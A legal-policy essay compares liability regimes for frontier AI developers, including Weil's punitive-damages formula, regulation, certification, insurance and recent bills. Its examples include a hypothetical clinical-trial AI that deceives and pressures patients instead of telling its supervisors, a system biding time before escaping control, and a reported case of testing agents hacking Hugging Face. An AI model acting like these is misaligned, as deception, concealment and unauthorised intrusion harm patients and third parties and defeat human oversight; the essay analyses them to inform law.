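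Weil's solution is for governments to subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not help, because the developer would receive it whether or not its model answered questions about medicine. Only a subsidy for particular answers would encourage the developer to let the model give them, and no government is likely to be able to run one. This is a convincing objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but it is weaker if a legislature limits strict liability to catastrophes, since advice about drug doses does not cause them.

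*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes such a limit, modelled on the law for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", nobody else would be liable for them, and the law would cap developers' liability so that insurers could cover it. The paper argues that extremely large liabilities would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. Weil rejects a cap, which he thinks makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He is also less worried about developers doing less, because he thinks a developer should slow down when its expected liability begins to rival the benefits of its system.

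Strict liability also appeals to many legal scholars because AI models are so opaque that plaintiffs may find it nearly impossible to prove carelessness. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that the usual argument leaves out the cost of insuring against injuries. He argues that, once that cost is included, strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect.

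### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Even strict liability can't make a developer pay the full damages for a disaster that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when their systems cause smaller accidents.

On AXRP, he imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth $50 billion to the company. His interviewer mentioned that US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80 quadrillion. One millionth of that is $80 billion, so the gamble is bad for everyone else.

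Weil's main example of a smaller accident is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part instead of telling its human supervisors. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The company did not intend any of this, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. The company would pay ordinary compensation for the injuries, and on top of that punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil sets out the calculation, gives each plaintiff's share as

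S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

- S is the punitive award to this plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- CP is this plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm for which people could practically collect compensation.
- EP shows how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
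- EA is the average of that figure across all the compensable injuries.

Suppose the clinical trial system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million. Ten patients each suffered $2 million of harm, as the developer should have expected, so CT is $20 million and each patient's share is a tenth. The system deceived five of them. Precautions that halved their injuries would have cut the catastrophic risk by 40%, which gives an EP of 0.8. Ordinary dosing mistakes harmed the other five, whose EP is 0.2. The average, EA, is 0.5.

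Each deceived patient receives $100 million × 0.1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = $16 million in punitive damages. Each patient harmed by a dosing mistake receives $100 million × 0.1 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = $4 million. The ten awards total $100 million, the expected harm from the catastrophe, and most of the money goes to the cases that reveal the dangerous fault.

The example assumes that the injuries were almost certain. If their probability had been only one in ten, CT would have been $2 million, and each award would have to be ten times larger for the developer to expect to pay $100 million. Weil's post defines CT as expected harm, but also says that estimating it means measuring the harm the system has actually done. With that method, the awards would still total $100 million, so the developer would expect to pay only $10 million.

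Chen et al. give the general idea some theoretical support. In their model, making developers pay damages above the actual harm for ordinary losses can leave society better off, even if it discourages some research.

### Which probability would the jury use?

To calculate N, a jury has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which is the judgment that a duty of reasonable care was supposed to spare everyone from making in advance. Suppose the possible harm is $100 billion, more than the developer could pay. The expert who puts the probability at 0.02% would set N at $20 million, while the one who puts it at 4% would set N at $4 billion. A court can sometimes decide a negligence case without choosing between the two estimates, but under Weil's formula any change in the estimate changes the award.

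Weil accepts that people disagree deeply about the risk. He told AXRP that he expects experts on each side to testify and juries to choose a figure, as they already do for pain and suffering. Jurors would consider the risk from one system rather than from AI as a whole, and they could learn from how it failed. He would have specialists test the system for particular routes to disaster. If they estimated a 10% chance that a system could escape its developer's control, and a 1% chance that it would try if it could, that route would have a probability of 0.1%. Adding up the expected harm from each route would give a minimum for N, since testers will not have thought of every route.

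He also doesn't think juries need to be accurate, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But suppose juries believe each of the two experts half the time. The developer would expect to pay about $2 billion, which is half the right amount if the high estimate is correct and 100 times the right amount if the low one is. Random errors cancel out only if they are centred on the true risk, which nobody knows. The hindsight experiments also give some reason to expect a consistent bias, because jurors would estimate the danger after seeing the system hurt people.

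In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls the estimate a "formidable epistemic challenge" but replies that any programme to reduce AI risk must assume one, at least implicitly. That is true, but jurors using the formula need a dollar figure, whereas legislators can vote for a duty of care without one.

He also told AXRP that regulation is even more demanding, because officials have to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it. His formula still requires some knowledge of what to do, because a jury estimating EP has to decide how much the precautions against this injury would also have reduced the chance of catastrophe. That may be harder than deciding whether a careful developer would have taken those precautions.

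Weil would also make insurance compulsory, because sceptical developers might ignore the threat of punitive damages. They would then have to convince an insurer that their systems were safe.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a simpler calculation, which Weil discussed on the podcast AXRP. Punitive damages would rise by a fixed formula with the number of warning signs on a checklist, such as whether the system was improving itself, so jurors would not have to estimate a probability. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and points out that many of the signs are matters of degree. He would support a legislature writing a better formula into law if juries could easily estimate its inputs. That would return part of the disagreement to the legislature, which would have to decide how much each sign mattered.

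### Would the Constitution allow these awards?

Weil's proposal would require dropping the rule that punitive damages need malice or recklessness, because a developer can create a serious risk without either. He would also want a legislature to announce the new rules before the first accident that could lead to such damages, since developers can't respond to a penalty they don't expect.

A legislature could not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. In the clinical trial example, a deceived patient receives $16 million in punitive damages on top of $2 million in compensation. A court might uphold that 8 to 1 ratio. If the injuries had been only 10% likely, the punitive award would be $160 million, and a court would probably reject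 the 80 to 1 ratio.

Weil could rely on *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court allowed $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim much more. But the potential harm in that case was to the person suing, while most of the harm in N would fall on strangers. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, though jurors may consider the danger to others when deciding how badly the defendant behaved. That could justify a larger award, but not obviously one that adds up the expected harm to everyone else.

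### How many small accidents come before a large one?

Punitive damages can deter a catastrophe only if developers expect smaller accidents to come first. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten near misses, only ten times that amount. He told AXRP that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. Punitive damages would therefore need 500 near misses to cover a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a system that waits for its chance to escape might not cause any.

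Developers could also make near misses rarer without making a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose the company in the clinical trial has a person check every patient's consent form, which prevents half of the injuries but leaves the system as deceptive as before. Weil's formula handles this quite well, because the total compensable harm falls by half, so each remaining injury accounts for twice as large a share of N and the company's total punitive damages stay at $100 million.

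If the checks prevent every injury, however, the company would save the full $120 million in compensation and punitive damages, while the system would still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. Even if a few accidents remain, the award for each one grows as accidents become rarer, until it exceeds what the company can pay or a court will allow. Higher punitive damages increase what a developer gains by eliminating the small accidents that would have warned everyone else.

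### When a model behaves like a wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but change it in two ways. The first is to widen the duty of care. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test an AI sales agent, and the agent defrauds a customer. Because the customer lost only money, the developer probably owed him no duty under existing law. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot draws her into sexual conversations may have no claim either. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate wrongs, such as fraud) if a person took them.

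He rejects broader duties. If developers had a general duty not to cause distress, users could sue when a company retired a model they had become attached to, as some had to GPT-4o. If everyone had a duty not to enable fraud, a programming teacher might be liable for a pupil's fraud. He thinks the narrower duty is fair to developers partly because many of them have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating as a result.

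Ramakrishnan's other proposal is the malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone. Courts already allow similar inferences under *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". For example, a passer-by hit by a barrel falling from a warehouse window doesn't have to show what the workers did wrong.

Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning if a chatbot told a psychotic man that his mother was plotting to kill him, and the man then killed her. He would not apply it if a lawyer told the chatbot he was researching suicide cases, asked about the height of nearby bridges, and later jumped from one. A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates clear public expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's intentions for the model. In a stronger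 version of the doctrine, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

The inference is weaker for a model than for a barrel, because so many people use the model. Suppose a careful developer's chatbot goes badly wrong once in ten million conversations, and a careless developer's once in a million. Over a billion conversations each, the careful developer should expect 100 failures and the careless one 1,000. Both will face lawsuits, so a jury can learn very little from a single failure about which kind of developer it is judging. The failure rate would be much better evidence, and the developer has the records that show it. This is an argument for the stronger version, which would require the developer to produce them.

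The doctrine could also give plaintiffs less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan thinks they would still look for evidence, because juries award more when a company has behaved badly. He also finds it unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation so that the public can learn from it.

### What would a court have to know?

| | What the court must decide | Does it need the chance of a catastrophe? |
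|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Whether a careful developer would have taken a particular precaution | Only if the precaution is expensive |
| Strict liability | Whether the activity is abnormally dangerous even with care | Roughly, once for each kind of activity |
| Weil's punitive damages | How much catastrophic harm the developer risked, and how closely the accident was connected to it | Yes, as a number in each case |
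| Malfunction doctrine | Whether the model behaved like a human wrongdoer | No |

To apply strict liability to the July attack on Hugging Face, a judge would have to find that testing agents with strong hacking abilities is abnormally dangerous. Few companies do such testing, so common usage would be less of an obstacle than it is for chatbots. But the Restatement's test concerns physical harm, and Hugging Face may have suffered only financial loss.

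To award punitive damages under Weil's formula, a jury would have to estimate the chance that OpenAI's agents would do something far worse, such as shutting down a hospital network. It would also have to decide how far that chance would have fallen with better containment.

The malfunction doctrine would be much easier to apply, because breaking into another company's computers would have been a crime if OpenAI's employees had done it. Ramakrishnan's wider duty could also cover what Hugging Face spent investigating and repairing its systems. The jury could reach a verdict without deciding how close the agents came to a disaster, but OpenAI would then pay only for the damage the agents did.

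## Would regulators, certifiers or insurers judge the risk better?

All the liability rules compared so far leave a judge or jury to decide what a developer owes, usually after someone has been hurt. A legislature could instead give much of that work to a government agency that acts before release, a private body that certifies developers, or an insurer that sets a price for covering them. None of them knows the true probability of a catastrophe either. They differ from courts mainly in when they must decide and who loses if they are wrong.

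### When does regulation work better than liability?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether officials or companies know more about the danger, whether a company could pay for the harm it causes, whether it might never be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability has the advantage if companies know more than officials, as Weil thinks they do about frontier AI. But a government may know more about how terrorists try to obtain pathogens, and an agency that collected every developer's test results might notice a danger that no single company could see. A court deciding a negligence claim also needs much of the same technical information as a regulator, because it must decide which precautions were worth taking.

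A developer may be unable to pay for the harm a catastrophe causes. That is a reason to regulate catastrophic risks, because an agency can fine a developer or delay a release while the company still has money to lose. Even a developer that could pay may never face a lawsuit. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved.

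For other harms, nobody has a good claim against a developer that contributed indirectly. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that causes harm. He accepts that no court would plausibly hold Meta liable, so liability gives Meta no reason to consider that effect.

Shavell (2012) shows in a simplified model that negligence liability costs less to enforce than regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only if harm occurs, while regulators ordinarily check it whether or not anyone has been hurt. Suppose an agency examines ten releases a year at $5 million each, while liability would lead to one case every twenty years that costs $200 million to litigate. Regulation then costs $50 million a year and litigation an average of $10 million.

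If the harm to avoid is $100 billion, the extra $40 million is worth spending only if the agency cuts the yearly probability of that harm by more than 0.04 percentage points. An expert who puts the whole risk at 0.02% a year would call the agency a waste of money, while one who puts it at 4% would think the agency worthwhile even if it removed only a fiftieth of the risk. The choice between courts and regulators therefore depends partly on the same disputed estimate of risk.

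A legislature can combine regulation with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability is too weak if companies can avoid paying. For example, an agency could require every developer to run a basic set of tests, and the threat of lawsuits could push a developer that knows its model is unusually dangerous to do more.

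### Should tort law fill the gaps or come first?

Many people in this debate want both regulation and tort liability, but disagree about which to rely on more. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They want tort law to fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI properly, and to support the regulator after that. Courts can adapt to a new danger without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may also find it harder to win over judges in many states than a single agency. And a developer that breaks a safety rule without the regulator noticing may still have to pay damages if someone gets hurt.

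For these reasons, they would be cautious about letting a developer escape liability just because it had complied with regulations. But they doubt that tort law can lead, partly because cases take years or even decades and most end in settlements.

Weil replies that a regulator has to estimate the risk too, with less information than a jury has after an accident. He also argues that developers who expect to pay for harm would probably take the obviously worthwhile precautions anyway. Regulation would then matter mostly for precautions of doubtful value, where officials are likely to be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

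The jury does know more, but in a catastrophe that knowledge comes too late to help the victims. The claim about obvious precautions also leaves out developers who doubt the risk or could not pay damages, and who might skip a precaution that almost everyone else considers worthwhile.

A regulator can also make rival developers act together, which is difficult for courts judging one developer at a time. In the earlier example of two rivals, neither had enough reason to pause alone, but a pause by both would have prevented more expected harm than it cost. An agency could order both to pause, although it would need to believe the estimates behind the example, and it could not order foreign rivals to join them.

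The two sides are closer than they appear. Weil wants legislatures, not judges, to make the new liability rules, and he would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release its model unless it found an affordable policy or investors willing to put up the money instead. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid", and in effect the insurer would be licensing the model.

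He also sees a case for regulating open models directly, and for government help against foreign hackers, because a private company may be unable to keep them out however strong the threat of a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan still considered regulation urgent in 2026.

### Could a private certificate replace a court's judgment?

Some proposals would have private bodies judge a developer's precautions before release. The state would license several certifiers, and each would publish its standards and audit the developers that signed up. A developer that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. Bills that lawmakers have considered, including California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 3444, differ in how they offer legal protection to developers that meet set conditions.

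The strongest protection is a full safe harbour, under which a certified developer could not be liable for negligence. A weaker one is a presumption of care, under which a court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would change little unless the law also required stronger proof than usual, such as "clear and convincing" evidence.

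Either kind of protection could lead a developer to release a useful product it would otherwise withhold. In the earlier example, a free model would have earned its developer $5 million, but the developer withheld it because it expected to pay $6 million in damages, based on $10 million in expected harm and a 60% chance that a court would find the developer careless. If a $1 million certificate cut that chance to 10%, the developer would expect to pay $1 million in damages and $2 million in total, so it would release the model.

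The certificate also reduces hindsight bias, since the certifier judges the risk before anyone knows what will happen. But someone still has to decide how much testing a certificate should require, and that depends on how dangerous the models are, which the legislature hasn't settled.

A certifier may set that amount too low because developers choose and pay the certifier. Suppose one certifier requires $50 million of tests and another requires $5 million, and both certificates give the same protection. Most developers would choose the cheaper one unless their customers or investors insisted on the other. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that assessed their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

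A lax certificate could leave the public worse off than no certificate. An uncertified developer could still be sued for skipping the other $45 million of tests, while a developer with a full safe harbour could not. A legislature could reduce this danger by letting officials withdraw a certifier's licence, by cancelling the protection of a developer that hid test results, or by making careless certifiers pay part of the damages.

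Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers, and that a cap on liability could persuade them to take part. They point to aviation, where independent checks of software have given companies more certainty about liability without stopping innovation. That precedent is encouraging, but a certifier of frontier models would have much less experience to draw on than aviation authorities, which have investigated crashes for decades and know a good deal about their causes.

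A full safe harbour is easiest to defend for a product such as a vaccine, because lawsuits could drive away the manufacturer and leave millions of people unprotected. For a model with smaller benefits and a less certain danger, a legislature could let victims sue a certified developer but reduce the damages. The developer would gain some certainty and still have a reason to look for dangers that its certifier missed.

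### How does an insurer turn a disagreement into a price?

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $10 billion if a developer's model causes a catastrophe. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $2 million a year if the yearly probability is 0.02%, and $400 million if it is 4%. An insurer that thinks the two estimates are equally likely has to plan for an average of $201 million, and it will charge more than that to cover its expenses and the risk of a huge loss.

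An insurer can use estimates that a judge might exclude as too speculative, and it can change the price each year as it learns more. The price also gives the developer a reason to investigate the risk, whereas negligence law can discourage testing. If the developer could convince the insurer that the low estimate was right, the average cost of cover would fall from $201 million to $2 million. The developer might still hide unfavourable results, so the insurer would need access to all the results.

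Insurance could also change what a sceptical developer does. The sceptic in an earlier example skipped a test that cost $5 million because it thought the test was worth only $100,000. An insurer that thought the test was worth $20 million could offer developers a discount of up to that amount for running it, and even the sceptic would then run it.

Competition can push the price of insurance below what the risk justifies. Suppose three insurers put the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%. Their average yearly costs for $10 billion of cover would be $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The developer will buy from the first, so the price it pays reflects the most optimistic estimate. Even if the 2% estimate is right, the cheapest insurer has about a 90% chance of going five years without a claim, and its managers may seem to have judged the risk well until the catastrophe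 happens. The insurer might then be unable to pay, just like the developer.

### When would insurers reduce the risk?

Insurance spreads a loss among many people, but it can also make the loss more likely, because someone with full cover has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this effect.

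Trout first gives reasons why companies would take too little care without insurance. They may be unable to pay for the harm, expect a government bailout, or have overconfident founders. He also finds that frontier AI companies are racing for market share and lack an incentive to pay for safety research that helps everyone. A serious accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage, so it has less reason to be careful.

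Insurers then have to address these problems. They can make developers pay the first part of any loss, charge them less for safer practices, inspect them, refuse to cover the worst of them, or fund safety research. Trout also notes that some insurers have lobbied governments for stricter rules. But critics of relying on insurers have found some that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

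He concludes that insurers are especially useful for catastrophic accidents that hurt strangers. Customers who get hurt can stop buying a company's product, so the company already has some reason to protect them. The widow in the airport example had never used the model, so she could not punish its developer that way.

Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurance market to appear by itself. He proposes that governments require cover for catastrophic risks only, and encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would not risk losing business to a more optimistic rival. He would also bar pure captives, meaning insurers that a developer owns and that cover only that developer. With a captive, no outsider would have to put money behind the claim that a model was safe. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which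 has an obvious interest in this kind of insurance, though he reports that it did not fund the research.

The amount of cover limits what even a good insurer can achieve. In the earlier example, a precaution costing $800 million reduced the probability of a $5 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. An insurer with a limit of $10 billion, which Weil says is about the most that current policies pay, would save only $10 million on average from that precaution, so it would not offer a discount large enough to pay for it. The developer in that example was worth $500 billion and already had much more to lose than its insurer. Compulsory insurance would have more effect on a developer worth $1 billion, which would otherwise ignore most of a $10 billion loss.

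### What did Congress do about nuclear power?

In 1957, electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers had no record of such accidents. The insurers formed pools and offered $60 million of cover for each plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money and protected the industry from any liability beyond the combined amount.

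The industry has since replaced nearly all of the government's share for commercial plants. Today the operator of a large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across around 95 reactors. Above that limit, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides whether to help. Victims of a serious accident generally don't have to prove carelessness, because the operators give up the defence that they weren't careless. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

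This arrangement gives each operator a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since it could have to pay for their accidents. If six AI developers shared a $15 billion layer equally, each could owe $2.5 billion for a catastrophe caused by another, so each would want to know whether the others had cancelled any tests. They might need an exemption from competition law to agree on common precautions.

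But $15 billion is only 0.3% of a $5 trillion loss. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. Weil argues that the nuclear bargain suits AI badly because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. His objection to a cap is strongest if the cap comes without strict safety rules. Congress never relied on insurance alone to keep reactors safe, and federal inspectors can shut a reactor down.

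### Pricing something that has never happened

The history of nuclear insurance shows that insurers can cover a new danger without knowing its probability to within a factor of ten. Nuclear insurers offered a small fixed amount of cover, shared it among many companies, and put part of each premium in a reserve that they refunded years later if claims stayed low. These methods limited what they could lose if they had misjudged the chance of a meltdown.

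Engineers could also estimate how often a reactor might fail by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies. An AI insurer could try the same method on the steps towards a catastrophe, starting with how often testers get past a safeguard. It would have much more trouble estimating how many criminals would make a serious attempt, or whether a model would behave differently outside the tests. Each new model might also fail in ways its predecessor did not. Trout looks to insurers' experience with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism for guidance.

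Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage connected with generative AI from businesses' general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It would apply to almost any claim involving the use or development of AI.

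These exclusions suggest that developers can't count on ordinary policies, but they don't show that insurers think a catastrophe is likely. The exclusions apply to ordinary businesses and to common claims such as defamation by a chatbot, and an insurer may exclude a risk just because it can't yet price it. If a legislature made catastrophe insurance compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would become a ban for any developer without investors rich enough to replace the insurer. The legislature would also have to choose how much cover to require, which is hard without some view of how large the danger is.

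### Who has to estimate what, and when?

| | When it decides | What it must estimate | What happens if its estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court applying reasonable care | Usually after harm | Whether a precaution seemed worth its cost before release | Victims may get nothing, and other developers may take less care |
| Regulator | Before release | How much risk to accept, and which precautions will achieve it | The public suffers the harm |
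| Certifier | Before release and at each audit | Whether the developer's precautions are good enough | A careless developer may keep its legal protection |
| Insurer | Before release and at each renewal | Its average payout, up to the policy limit | It loses its own money, but only up to that limit |

Suppose a developer wants to cancel its last month of tests on biological misuse. Before anyone was hurt, a regulator could order it to run them, a certifier could withhold its certificate, and an insurer could raise its premium. Each would need at least a rough view of what harm the tests would prevent. A court could often wait to form its view until someone had been hurt and it had the company's records and testimony from experts who disagreed.

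## Have later bills kept a duty of reasonable care?

Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no American state appears to have enacted a general duty of reasonable care for developers of the largest AI models. California, New York and Illinois have instead required these developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue developers, and in September 2026 senators discussed a federal duty of care that an official could enforce before anyone was hurt. By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

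### Disclosure in place of a duty

Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's next bill on the subject, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8, close to the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the country and SB 1047 as a stricter version.

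The law has four main requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before they offer a new model to others, send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, among other things.

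But SB 53 does not require the framework to be adequate. If a developer promises two days of tests for biological misuse and carries them out, the Attorney General has no case against it under SB 53, even if a careful company would have tested for two months. If the developer promised two months and stopped after two days, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed $20 million for a first violation by the developer of a model trained with $200 million of computing power.

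The legislature did mention care in the law's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It found that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings explain why legislators acted but don't impose duties, so the standard of care still comes from ordinary negligence law. The legislature also found that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. That is a reason to gather evidence before deciding what developers must do. It would appeal to someone unsure how large the risk is, though the findings don't present it as an answer to disagreement among experts.

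Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that the state has few ways to discover a violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it expects enforcement to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The objection is strongest when a company runs tests privately and misreports the results. Someone who sued for negligence could demand the records, but only after being injured.

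New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which meant roughly 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, as under SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the prohibition and largely followed SB 53. Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark with California, so disagreement about the risk doesn't seem to have caused the change.

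Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to this model. How much an audit resembles a judgment about reasonable care depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, but needs some view of the danger to decide whether those tests were adequate. A House draft from June 2026 would have asked auditors to do both, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

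Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care for AI developers a few months before the SB 1047 veto, although for a different harm. Its 2024 AI Act required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The duty never took effect. Legislators postponed the Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

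### Protection from liability

Illinois lawmakers also considered SB 3444, which OpenAI backed. It would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms if they had published their safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill does not appear to have become law.

SB 3444 would have made a developer's own beliefs matter more in court. A person is usually reckless only if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. The sceptical developer skipped a $5 million test because it sincerely thought the test was worth only $100,000. A court applying reasonable care could find that a sensible company would have valued the test more highly, but under SB 3444 the developer's sincere disbelief would probably have protected it. Victims would have had to prove what its managers believed, and they would have had little evidence if the company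 had never investigated the danger.

The bill would also have treated large harms more leniently than small ones. A developer might have owed nothing if its carelessness contributed to hundreds of deaths, but could still have owed damages if the same carelessness contributed to only one. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so bankruptcy already limits what it pays for the largest harms. That weakens one possible argument for the leniency, that the threat of enormous damages might keep useful models off the market.

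An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Newsom signed the bill without that protection. A developer can still show a court its certificate as evidence of care, but the court decides how much weight to give it.

### Wider liability in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle a question that courts are still considering in the chatbot cases. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Individuals, state attorneys general and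 the US Attorney General could all sue.

To prove that a design was defective, a plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, which is close to asking what a careful developer would have done differently. If a chatbot coached a teenager towards suicide, his parents might point to a version that ended such conversations. A plaintiff who argued that the model should never have been released would have more trouble finding an alternative design. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the harm was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. This resembles the inference Ramakrishnan proposes for models that behave like criminals.

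The senators' reasons had little to do with catastrophe. Durbin said that technology companies had designed chatbots to protect their profits, not their users. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" The comparison fits a product that has injured a child, but it doesn't help a court decide how much a developer should spend to prevent a disaster that has never happened. National Law Review notes that some critics found the bill's standards too vague to guide companies, while others thought it would stifle innovation.

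Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a broader draft in March 2026. It would impose a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm and make developers strictly liable in some cases. Plaintiffs could recover for financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The hotel owner who lost guests after the airport attack might therefore have a claim, which American courts would normally reject. Plaintiffs would not have to identify a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal evaluations.

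The attack on Hugging Face led to narrower proposals. In autumn 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the federal law against computer hacking. MeriTalk reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to implement "reasonable safeguards" when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. A company that knowingly ran the agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage.

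This bill comes closest of those in Congress to the duty in SB 1047, though it covers only hacking. OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber capabilities in July, so it could hardly deny knowing about those capabilities. A court would mainly have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and it would have records of earlier escapes to judge the danger by.

The criminal part of the bill could be much harder to enforce, because a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. If one credible expert says a $5 million monitoring system was obviously worthwhile and another says it was a waste of money, jurors may well have a reasonable doubt. The same evidence might be enough for a civil verdict.

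Murphy said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". According to MeriTalk, Hawley criticized companies for warning that they might lose control of their products while refusing to answer for the damage. Because he relied on the companies' own warnings, he didn't need to decide which experts were right.

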